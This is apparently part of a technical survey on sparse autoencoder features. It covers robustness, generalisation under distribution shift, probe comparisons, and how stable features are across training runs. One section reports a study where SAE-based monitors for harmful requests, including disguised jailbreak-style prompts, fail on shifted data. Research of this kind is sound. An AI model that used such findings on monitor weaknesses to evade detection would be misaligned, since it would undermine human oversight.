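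Some evidence is consistent with the idea that robust training reduces superposition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) compared image classifiers trained to withstand attacks of different strengths, and found that SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust ones better at the same sparsity. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports a similar but small effect, with reconstruction error 2.65% lower for a robustly trained model than for a standard one. Less superposition would explain both results by making activations easier for an SAE to reconstruct, but robust training could also simplify the activations in some other way.

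Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested the hypothesis more directly and found that its simple form is wrong. They train an SAE on a layer, calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs, and convert the shares into an effective number of features:

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6, because the weaker features count for less. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons in the layer, so a layer with two neurons would score 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

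Bereska and colleagues found that training small image classifiers against attacks could either raise or lower the effective number of features. If superposition caused vulnerability, this training should always lower it. The number rose to as much as twice its original value in networks that distinguished only two classes, and fell by up to 60% with ten classes. Larger networks were more likely to gain features and smaller ones to lose them. The researchers suggest that networks with spare capacity add features for defence, while those without it are limited to fewer. They leave open whether superposition has any causal effect on robustness.

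Both sides of this debate measure superposition with SAEs, so it is again hard to separate the model's effect from the SAE's. A robustly trained network might have a different amount of superposition, or its activations might suit the SAE better. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that poor reconstruction or spurious features can distort their count, and recommend using it only to compare networks. Similarly, if one model's SAE keeps more of its features under attack than another's, the difference may come from the model, so SAE designs can be compared fairly only when the SAEs are trained on the same activations.

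## Whether features hold up on new kinds of data

Researchers often find and label a feature on one kind of text, such as English web pages, and then use it on another, such as chat messages, financial filings or French. This change in data is called a *distribution shift*. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes two types. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change, for example from English to French, but the right label for any input stays the same. In *semantic shift*, the right label changes, for example when a company adopts a new definition of a harmful request. Most tests of SAE features concern covariate shift.

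A shift in the data can cause three failures. The SAE may reconstruct the new activations badly. A feature's label may not match what the feature responds to, as when a "living room" feature turns out to respond only to the English phrase. Or a classifier built on several features may stop working because it relied on a pattern found only in the old data. Each failure can occur without the others, and each needs a different remedy.

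Reconstruction limits what anyone can learn or change by working with features, because the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild is out of reach. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how models settle on an output language, expresses this limit as

relative fidelity = 1 − ‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖

If the squared length of the reconstruction error is a fifth of the activation's, the error is √0.2 ≈ 0.45 times as long as the activation, and the fidelity is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. Lower fidelity on new data is a warning that the features may not hold up there, but high fidelity doesn't show that they still match their labels.

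### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Most of the evidence concerns classifiers, or probes. Kantamneni and colleagues reasoned that if SAE features are the concepts a model uses, a probe limited to a few of them should be less likely to learn misleading patterns than one that can use any direction in the activations. They expected this advantage to matter most when the training data are poor or differ from the test data. They tested this on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B with the 113 datasets that later became sae-probes, using 16 or 128 features per probe. They compared these probes with ordinary methods, including logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks, all trained on the model's activations.

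For some conditions, they tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the ordinary methods. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation AUC and recorded its test AUC, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Suppose they pick an SAE probe with a test AUC of 0.91, but would otherwise have picked logistic regression, which scores 0.92. Adding SAE probes then lowers the test AUC by 0.01.

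This procedure works only if the validation data resemble the test data. With label noise and covariate shift they do not, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those settings.

| Condition | What they varied | Average result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing; up to 1,024 training texts | Slight loss; selected for 14 of 113 tasks |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training texts | No meaningful gain |
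| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive texts | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Covariate shift | Test texts of a new kind, 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

*From Kantamneni and colleagues.*

The selection procedure could put SAE probes at a disadvantage, since every extra method is another chance to pick one that did well on the validation data by luck. But SAE probes also did worse in direct comparisons. The results for the first four conditions were similar on Llama 3.1 8B.

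The researchers changed the language of the test texts for three of the eight shifted tasks, which ask whether a text contains a phrase such as "living room" or "social security". For three tasks about historical figures, they altered the spelling of names or substituted cartoon characters. The last two tasks use existing, harder versions of tests of grammar and logical entailment. The researchers trained each probe on the original texts and tested it on 300 shifted ones. Logistic regression usually held up better than the SAE probes. This part of the study used only one SAE, with about 131,000 features, so it can't show how much the result depends on the choice of SAE.

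### The "living room" feature

Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations. The SAE probes might have relied on irrelevant features that happened to predict the label in the training data, or the relevant features might have failed on the new data.

To test the first explanation, they took the eight best features for each of three tasks and had a language model rank them by how relevant their descriptions were. If irrelevant features were the problem, a probe with only the top-ranked feature should do better on shifted data than a probe with all eight. It did in two tasks, but AUC rose by only 0.024 and 0.052, far less than it had fallen under the shift. In the third task, the probe apparently needed all eight features.

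The second explanation fits the "living room" task better. The researchers trained the probe on English sentences and tested it on French translations.

| Description of the feature | AUC, English | AUC, French |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Locations, especially indoor spaces | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Technical terms in computing and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Materials in scientific experiments | 0.73 | 0.65 |

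*Four of the eight features, with shortened descriptions, from Kantamneni and colleagues.*

The best feature separated the English sentences almost perfectly. When the researchers translated "living room" into 15 languages, this feature was most active on the English phrase and did not fire on the French one. Its description was accurate for English, but "the English phrase 'living room'" would have been a better description. The feature with the least relevant description, about scientific experiments, had the highest AUC in French, and nobody has explained why. Selecting features by their descriptions would have removed that feature first.

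These sentences also can't show whether the SAE has another feature for the French phrase. If it does, the dictionary covers the concept and only the search for features failed.

### Good features that the search misses

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, by Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, is about this kind of search failure. They studied *answerability*, whether a model has the information it needs to answer a question, on five datasets:

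- passages with questions about them (SQuAD);
- a smaller set in the same style (IDK);
- yes-or-no questions about passages (BoolQ);
- equations, some of which include a variable with no given value;
- questions about the age of a person, who is either a well-known actor or has an invented name.

One study searched SAEs for Gemma 2, each with about 131,000 features, for individual features that best predicted whether a question was answerable. It used 2,000 SQuAD examples to select the features, then tested them on other datasets. On SQuAD, the best features at layer 31 had an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for ordinary probes. Results on the other datasets varied widely. Several features and the ordinary probe did well on equations, and a few features matched the probe on IDK. The SQuAD features did badly on BoolQ, and the probe did badly on the questions about actors.

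Separate searches of each dataset always found a feature with an accuracy above 80%. At layer 20, the good features for BoolQ, equations and actors were different from those found on SQuAD. The usual method, which picks the best feature on the available labelled data, can therefore miss features that would work on the new data. Finding them requires labels from the new data, which could also be used to train an ordinary probe.

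These results do not prove that any feature represents answerability in general. A feature for famous names would do well on the questions about actors, as would one for undefined variables on the equations. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on other datasets. If the model handles each kind of unanswerable question separately, there is no single feature for all of them to find.

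The ordinary probes were also unreliable. When Heindrich and colleagues retrained them on ten random samples of SQuAD, the probes' accuracy on the other datasets varied considerably from sample to sample. They therefore found no clear winner, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues did.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful user requests to Gemma 2 9B, including disguised ones. Their training data combined known harmful and harmless requests. Some of the harmful ones had added text meant to get past the model's safeguards. The researchers made others innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The test set for new kinds of data had 3,850 examples, which came from different sources and used different disguises and innocuous tasks.

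An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the shifted data. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit the training data and did almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the shifted data. Smith and colleagues had expected the SAE probes to hold up better than the linear probe on shifted data, because a probe with few inputs is less able to learn accidental patterns.

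They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. This probe can use any direction, so if it does worse than a probe trained on the original activations, the SAE has lost information.

| Loss compared with a probe on the activations | Ordinary test data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope SAE | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

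*From Smith and colleagues.*

The loss was negligible on familiar data, but on shifted data it was about 27 times as large for the Gemma Scope SAE and about 16 times as large after the further training. The failure therefore comes partly from the reconstruction, not only from the choice of features for the probe. An ordinary test set would barely have shown that the reconstruction lacked something important.

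Smith and colleagues list other possible reasons. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect dictionary. The SAE's features for some of the concepts involved may be missing or distorted. Accidental patterns may also have features of their own, in which case limiting the number of features does not protect against them. The researchers suspect a mixture of these reasons.

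The SAE did help the researchers clean the data. One of the features that best separated the two classes detected question marks, because only the harmless requests contained questions. They removed such differences before training any probes, which also made the ordinary probe's task fairer. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find similar flaws in their own datasets, then showed that ordinary probes could reveal them too.

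In a discussion of the results, the researcher Sam Marks objected that such experiments do not directly test how well an SAE decomposes activations. In his view, they test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Even with a perfect dictionary, sparse probes might not generalise much better than ordinary ones. Smith and colleagues partly agree, writing that they had become less sure that even an ideal SAE should perform better. The objection makes the results weaker evidence about feature quality, but it matters less to someone choosing a monitor, who needs to know which method works.

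### Results that favour SAEs

Two studies of text reached more favourable conclusions. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, trained classifiers on Gemma 2 features to detect toxic posts in several languages. They used all the features rather than a selected few, summing each one's values over the text and recording 1 if the sum was above 1 and 0 otherwise. In other languages, a classifier trained on English had an F1 15 to 20% lower than one trained on the language itself. Translating the texts into English first did not help.

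Across all pairs of languages, this method reached a higher peak F1 than ordinary probes, but its results varied more. A small set of features chosen by difference in means had a higher average F1 and varied less. Someone who can't test a classifier in the new language needs reliable results more than a high peak.

The comparison also favoured the SAE, because its features came from every token, while the ordinary probe used only the last one. On 60 of their datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat ordinary ones 2.2% of the time when both used the last token, and 19.6% of the time when the SAE probes used each feature's maximum over all tokens. The figure fell to 8.7% when the researchers also allowed an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to. Replacing feature values with 0 or 1 also made their SAE probes worse.

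The clearest positive result comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), which compared classifiers for finding names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to a shopping company's AI agent. For privacy reasons, the developers trained the classifiers on artificial messages and tested them on real ones in English and Japanese. SAE probes found more of the personal data in real messages than any other probe, including several that learned which tokens to attend to. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes when a prediction had to cover exactly the right tokens, and did better when partial matches counted. Rakuten put the SAE probes into use.

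Goodfire offers four explanations for the difference from earlier studies. The shift from artificial to real messages may be larger than the shifts in those studies. The SAE had only about 33,000 features, which may mean less feature splitting. The task was to classify individual tokens rather than whole texts. Much of the data was in Japanese, which the model studied, Llama 3.1 8B, does not officially support. In a separate test on artificial data, SAE probes beat ordinary probes in Japanese but not in English. This supports the last explanation, although the SAEs in that test also differed in other ways.

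The SAE's training data may matter too. Goodfire trained its SAE on a mixture of English and Japanese text, while the probes were trained without any real messages. The developers could have tested whether this mattered by repeating the comparison with an SAE trained only on English.

Olson and colleagues' results on images are more mixed than their summary suggests. They trained SAEs on three image models' representations of ImageNet photographs, then trained linear classifiers on either the SAE features or the original representations. They tested the classifiers on four other image collections with the same classes.

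| Accuracy (%) | New photos | Sketches | Difficult photos | Artworks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 75.2 | 67.6 |
| DINOv2 with SAE | 75.5 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| CLIP | 70.2 | 53.5 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 55.8 |
| CLIP with SAE | 72.5 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 55.8 | 55.4 |
| ResNet | 68.6 | 28.8 | 5.0 | 27.3 | 32.4 |
| ResNet with SAE | 66.4 | 25.4 | 2.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 |

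*From Olson and colleagues; averages calculated from their figures.*

Olson and colleagues conclude that SAE features generalise better than the original representations. With DINOv2, the SAE features were more accurate on three of the four collections, but accuracy on artworks fell by almost 9 points. Average accuracy across the four collections was lower with the SAE for all three models. The gains may also come partly from training the SAE on ImageNet, the same data used to train the classifiers, which the researchers suggest made the classes easier to fit.

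These studies differ in too many ways for a single cause to explain their results. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* attributes such disagreements to what each task requires, what information each method receives and which baseline it is compared with. In the text studies, SAE probes tended to do better when they used many features or many tokens, and worse when limited to a few features at one position. Probes that use only a few features are the easiest for a person to interpret, but they are often the least reliable on new data.

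### Features in other languages

Karne also used Serbian's two scripts to test whether features whose labels describe a meaning fire wherever that meaning occurs. The features failed to fire up to four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English, and failed more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script. Yet the sets of active features overlapped across languages, scripts and wordings, with an average Jaccard index of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for a random baseline. A dictionary can therefore have many features that work across languages even when individual features fire less widely than their labels imply. Karne suggests that a label describes how a feature behaves in the languages and scripts that the model saw most in training.

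Features that fire in many languages may not represent shared meaning. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) audits features active in at least four of six languages just before a model gives its final answer. They fired on punctuation before the answer, on words such as "is" that introduce it, and on markers of a new step. Such features are useful for following the structure of a solution, but they would raise a score for overlap between languages even if the model represented the content differently in each one.

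A feature can also be active in every language but have little effect, so its effect in a new language needs a separate test. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looked for features that start a translation in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. In each model, more than 20 features were frequently active in all the language settings used for the search. Nearly all of them had small or inconsistent effects when strengthened or ablated during translation. Only one feature in each model consistently improved translations when strengthened and made them worse when ablated, across 23 language settings.

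### The SAE's own training data

An SAE is less likely to learn features for a type of text that is rare in its training data. Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 were trained on web text formatted as user messages, not on real conversations. Smith and colleagues suspected that this had caused their poor results, so they trained the SAEs further on conversations. This closed about half of the gap between the best SAE probes and the ordinary probe, so unsuitable training data explain only part of the failure. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked about equally well, and adding the requests from the probing experiment to the training data made no clear difference.

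Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight newer SAE designs and found only a slight upward trend in probing performance, which was not statistically significant. A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for success on practical tasks.

Further training needs millions of tokens of the new kind of text. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, propose a cheaper repair that needs only about 2,000 unlabelled activations. They start from the idea that activations vary mostly along a few main directions, and that these directions rotate when the data change. The decoder still points along the old ones. They measure the mismatch as

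faithfulness gap Δ = ‖P_new − P_dec‖

P_new projects onto the main directions of the new activations, P_dec projects onto the main directions of the decoder, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose the decoder's only main direction is (1, 0) and the new activations all lie along (0.8, 0.6). Projecting an activation of length 1 onto the decoder's direction keeps 0.8² = 64% of its squared length and loses 36%. The gap is √0.72 ≈ 0.85. Lim and colleagues prove that the avoidable loss always lies between two multiples of the squared gap:

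(γ/2)Δ² ≤ avoidable loss ≤ (β/2)Δ²

Here γ and β depend on how unevenly the new activations are spread over their directions. Both are 1 in the example, which gives exactly 0.72/2 = 0.36.

The repair has two steps. The first rotates the decoder directions towards the main directions of the new activations while changing the decoder as little as possible. The second adjusts the individual directions to reconstruct the new activations better. Neither step changes the encoder. On GPT-2 Small, the procedure takes half a second.

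| Method | Filings: ablation effect | Filings: loss change | Prompts: ablation effect | Prompts: loss change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.667 | 0.0089 | 1.134 | 0.0406 |
| Further training on new data | 0.687 | 0.0068 | 1.155 | 0.0218 |
| New SAE trained on new data | 0.797 | 0.0065 | 1.276 | 0.0300 |
| New SAE trained on the model's own text | 0.683 | 0.0074 | 1.082 | 0.0278 |
| Decoder realignment | 0.809 | 0.0037 | 1.303 | 0.0017 |

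*TopK SAEs for GPT-2 Small, tested on financial filings and on prompts designed to cause false answers, from Lim and colleagues. "Ablation effect" is the normalised fall in the model's output score when the experimenters remove the 32 top features (higher is better); "loss change" is the change in prediction loss with the reconstruction in place (closer to 0 is better).*

On Llama 3.1 8B, the method was still the best of those tested, but the gains were small. The ablation effect rose from 0.789 to 0.794, and the loss change fell from 0.065 to 0.060.

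The gap is a poor measure of success by itself. In one test on a related kind of sparse dictionary, the rotation alone reduced the gap from 7.63 to 0, but the ablation effect fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The second step without the rotation raised the ablation effect to 0.85, although the gap was still 5.88. With both steps, the ablation effect was 0.96.

The encoder doesn't change, so every feature fires on the same texts, with the same strength, as before. A "living room" feature that doesn't fire on French text still doesn't, and a classifier built on feature values makes the same mistakes. The method addresses only the reconstruction failure. Better reconstruction from the same feature values means that some of the original error came from the decoder and not from missing information. Changing the decoder also changes what each feature adds to the activations, so earlier findings about a feature's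 effects may no longer hold.

### A test for distribution shift

SAEBench has no test of this kind, but a suite could add one without new theory. The experimenters would choose features and write their labels on one domain, such as encyclopedia articles, and fix everything at that point, including the threshold above which a feature counts as firing. They would then measure the following on new texts from the same domain and from a second one, such as chat messages:

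- the precision and recall of each feature as a detector of what its label describes;
- its firing rate;
- the SAE's reconstruction error;
- the accuracy of a classifier built on several features;
- the accuracy of a probe on the model's activations, as a control.

They would train the classifier and the probe only on the first domain. The invented numbers below show four possible results on the second domain for a feature labelled "medicine". Each case uses 1,000 texts about medicine and 1,000 others.

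| | Precision | Recall | Firing rate | Unexplained variance | Feature classifier | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First domain | 0.90 | 0.90 | 50% | 20% | 93% | 95% |
| Poor reconstruction | 0.90 | 0.45 | 25% | 45% | 70% | 94% |
| Wrong label | 0.60 | 0.60 | 50% | 21% | 91% | 94% |
| Fragile classifier | 0.90 | 0.89 | 49% | 21% | 68% | 94% |
| Control also fails | 0.60 | 0.55 | 46% | 22% | 62% | 64% |

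*Invented numbers.*

In the case of poor reconstruction, the feature is usually right when it fires, but it misses more than half of the medical texts, and the unexplained variance has more than doubled. The probe still works, so the model represents the concept, and the SAE probably needs training on the new kind of text. If recall had fallen to 0.45 while the unexplained variance stayed at 20%, the feature would more likely be narrower than its label, as with "living room".

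In the wrong-label case, the feature fires on 600 medical texts and 400 others. Its firing rate is the same as before, so monitoring firing rates alone would not reveal the problem. The classifier still works because it can use other features. Relabeling the feature fixes the problem without replacing the SAE.

A classifier trained on sparse autoencoder features can fail in a new domain even though the "medicine" feature behaves as before. The classifier has probably given weight to other features that co-occurred with medical text only in the first domain, such as one for reference lists. Retraining it on a mixture of domains, or removing those features, might fix the problem.

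If the control also fails, the SAE may not be the cause. The model may not represent the concept in these texts, or the probe may have learned an accidental pattern. A new probe trained on the second domain would help distinguish these cases. If it reached 95%, the activations would contain the information, and the old probe would have failed to transfer.

Precision depends on the share of positive texts, so that share has to be the same in both domains. In the first domain, the feature fires on 90% of medical texts and 10% of others. If only 5% of texts were about medicine instead of 50%, its precision would be 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) = 0.32 instead of 0.90, even though the feature would fire at the same rates on both kinds of text.

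The collection behind sae-probes already includes both film reviews and Amazon reviews, so experimenters could look for a feature for positive sentiment in one and test it in the other. They would first have to make the labels agree, because the Amazon labels mark only whether a review gave five stars, and a four-star review can also be positive. Using the labels as they are would mix semantic shift with covariate shift.

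Researchers would also need to check the datasets for shortcuts. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, a single feature described as detecting mathematical or programming notation identified three news topics with an AUC of about 0.99, apparently because it tracked the length of the texts. Such a feature would pass the test if both domains had the same shortcut.

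## Whether retraining finds the same features

The tests so far score one trained SAE. If researchers train another on the same activations but from different random starting weights, it may learn different features. A feature that appears in only one run may reflect that run more than the language model. Researchers who have labelled such features, or used them to trace the model's behaviour, may have to redo that work for the next SAE. Rerunning an evaluation on one fixed SAE can also produce noisy scores, but that is a separate problem because the features stay the same.

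### Matching two dictionaries

Features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one SAE may correspond to feature 9,041 in another. To find such pairs, researchers compute the cosine similarity between each decoder direction in one SAE and each in the other. They then pair the features in one of two ways. *Best match* pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other SAE, so several features can share a partner. *One-to-one matching* gives every feature its own partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently.

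Two features usually count as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used this threshold for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma Scope, so the usual threshold may not suit every SAE.

Suppose SAEs A and B have three features each, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
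| A2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

*Invented numbers.*

With best match, A1 and A2 both pair with B1 and pass the threshold, so two of A's three features (67%) recur. With one-to-one matching, only one of them can pair with B1. The matching with the highest total similarity (0.95 + 0.60 + 0.30 = 1.85) pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3. Only the first pair passes, so the share falls to 33%. Some researchers also require the encoder weights to match. If the encoder weights of A1 and B1 had a similarity of only 0.6, no feature would count as shared.

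Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a score that needs no threshold, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

PW-MCC = (1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|

Here n is the number of features, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the decoder directions of the i-th pair in the best one-to-one matching. The example scores 1.85/3 ≈ 0.62, although only a third of the features have a close match.

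### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. For Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared 30%.

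Training more SAEs recovered some of the missing features, but slowly. With nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in each still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had good descriptions, so a high interpretability score doesn't show that a feature will recur. One fired on definite articles and other common words in legal language, and its description had a detection score of 0.91. Its nearest counterpart in another SAE was a poorly described feature for punctuation and short connecting words.

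Song and colleagues were more optimistic, reporting a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with about 16,000 features on Pythia-160M. Common features were more consistent, with an average similarity of 0.96 for the most frequently active group and 0.51 for the rarest. In their tests on artificial data, when an SAE had twice as many features as the data, its decoder directions matched the ground truth closely (0.95), but separate runs agreed less well with one another (0.77). The spare features could duplicate different ground-truth features in each run. Excess width can therefore lower PW-MCC even when the SAE's directions are correct.

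The largest study of this question is by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64, and again varied only the starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, they estimated a *reappearance probability*:

p̂ = number of other SAEs with a match / 95

Two features match if their decoder directions have a similarity of at least 0.7. A feature's p̂ is the fraction of the other SAEs that contain a match for it, so a feature with a match in 76 of the 95 other SAEs has a p̂ of 0.80. The average p̂ was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature *stable* if its p̂ is at least 0.95 and *unstable* if it is at most 0.05. About 52% of features were stable, 10% were unstable and 38% were in between.

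### Why 30% and 0.75 can both be right

The two figures can be compared, because the average reappearance probability is also the expected share of one SAE's features with a match in another. But they come from very different conditions, since Llama 3 8B is much larger than GPT-2 and its SAEs had eight times as many features. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider SAEs, although Gerasimov and colleagues found that the effect of width varied. At layer 7 of GPT-2, quadrupling the width hardly changed the share of stable features, while at layer 7 of Pythia-160M it raised the unstable share from 6% to 47%.

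The matching rules also differ. Paulo and Belrose required the encoder weights to agree, but Gerasimov and colleagues did not. Whether features are paired by best match or one-to-one seems to matter little, since the two methods gave nearly identical sets of matched features in the GPT-2 study.

SAE design probably doesn't explain this gap, because both teams mainly used TopK, but it does affect repeatability. Both found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs, whereas Song and colleagues found the reverse. Song and colleagues tuned each design to maximise PW-MCC, so they did not compare designs at equal sparsity. Their ReLU SAEs also had many rarely active features, which lowered the average. Nobody has varied model, width, design and matching rule one at a time, so each one's contribution is unclear.

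### What the unstable features do

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable features matter by setting randomly chosen features from each group to zero. Unstable features fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers zeroed four unstable features for every stable one. Zeroing the stable features still harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. This result is an average over random samples, so an individual unstable feature could matter for a particular task.

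Unstable features mostly tracked the surface form of text. A typical unstable feature was described as "the substring 'wr' at the start of words", and a typical stable one as "the phrase 'so as to'". Among descriptions that scored above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable features and 11% of those for stable features. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

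The regions of activation space that these features covered did recur, so the features were not random noise. For example, suppose one SAE has three features along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has features along (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Every cosine between the two sets is 2/3 or −1/3, so no pair passes the 0.7 threshold, but both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

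In GPT-2, the main directions of one SAE's unstable features accounted for other SAEs' unstable features almost as well as those SAEs' own main directions did. But the shared region is large, with about 500 effective dimensions out of 768, compared with about 620 for stable features.

An experiment on artificial data showed that a shared subspace is enough to cause instability. Of 100 ground-truth features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds almost always recovered the 80, while features from the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. Gerasimov and colleagues note that this does not prove that all instability in real models has the same cause.

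### Similar directions with different effects

As in feature sharding, two features with similar decoder directions can fire on different inputs, so a match doesn't guarantee that they are interchangeable. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. The experiment removes a feature, then separately removes its match in another SAE, and compares the changes in the model's output:

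error = Σ‖effect of match − effect of feature‖² / Σ‖effect of feature‖²

The sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the original effect.

| Setting | All matched pairs that pass | Close matches that pass |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half width | 70% | 89% |

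*From Li; close matches have encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7, and their percentages are calculated from Li's counts.*

Many of the close matches failed, and none of the other pairs passed. Geometry partly explains the failures among close matches. Even if two features always fire together with equal strength, a decoder similarity of 0.7 gives an error of 2 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6 in what they add to the activations. The similarity would have to be above 0.875 for the error to fall below 0.25. Comparing these additions directly, without running the rest of the model, predicted the result of the full test for about 99% of pairs. A suite could therefore use this comparison for most pairs and run the full test on a sample.

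### Predicting stability from one run

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict from a single run which features would recur. (This is not the group that realigned decoders to new data.) Their best predictor was *neighbour crowding*, a feature's average decoder similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features were more likely to recur, although the researchers had expected isolated features to be the most stable because every run should be forced to find them.

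In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, crowding alone separated stable from unstable features with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency. A classifier using both and four other statistics reached 0.87. It worked almost as well on larger Pythia models, but it did so on GPT-2 only after the researchers rescaled the statistics. These scores leave out rarely active features and those that recurred in some runs but not others, so they overstate how well the method would classify all the features in a dictionary.

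A crowded feature could also pass the threshold by matching one of its true counterpart's neighbours. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when the features fired. Matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches had almost none, so the matches seem genuine. This result is compatible with the finding that unstable features occupy fewer dimensions, because 500 dimensions leave plenty of room for features to be far apart.

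### Canonical units

Even if retraining always produced the same dictionary, that dictionary might not contain the model's basic concepts. Leask and colleagues call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature divides into simpler ones). Retraining from new seeds tests only uniqueness. Leask and colleagues examined completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different widths.

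*SAE stitching* tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by adding features to it from a larger one. Features without a close match in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so it had been missing information. Features with a close match tended to make reconstruction worse, because the combined SAE then represented the same information twice.

Atomicity, meaning that a feature can't be split into smaller ones, can be tested with a *meta-SAE*, a second SAE trained on the decoder directions of the first. One meta-SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Sparsity encourages SAEs to learn combined features like this one. An SAE could represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which would be active for a blue square. If it instead had nine features, one for each combination, only one would be active.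 Even if every training run learned the same nine features, they would not be atomic, because each combines a colour and a shape.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a canonical dictionary, and recommend choosing the width to suit the task. Their evidence against atomicity is less conclusive than their evidence against completeness. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the model may still use a direction as a whole even if it can be split into parts.

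### A defect or several valid answers

One view is that instability is a defect that better training could remove. The differences between designs support this, although the more stable designs usually reconstruct less well:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
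| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

*SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2, from Gerasimov and colleagues. Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.*

Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of this trade-off by pooling features from several SAE training runs, removing near-duplicates, and building a new SAE from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. It scored slightly better on sparse probing and automated interpretability and slightly worse on SCR and TPP. Some of its features became less repeatable during the extra training, which suggests that unstable directions are useful for reconstruction.

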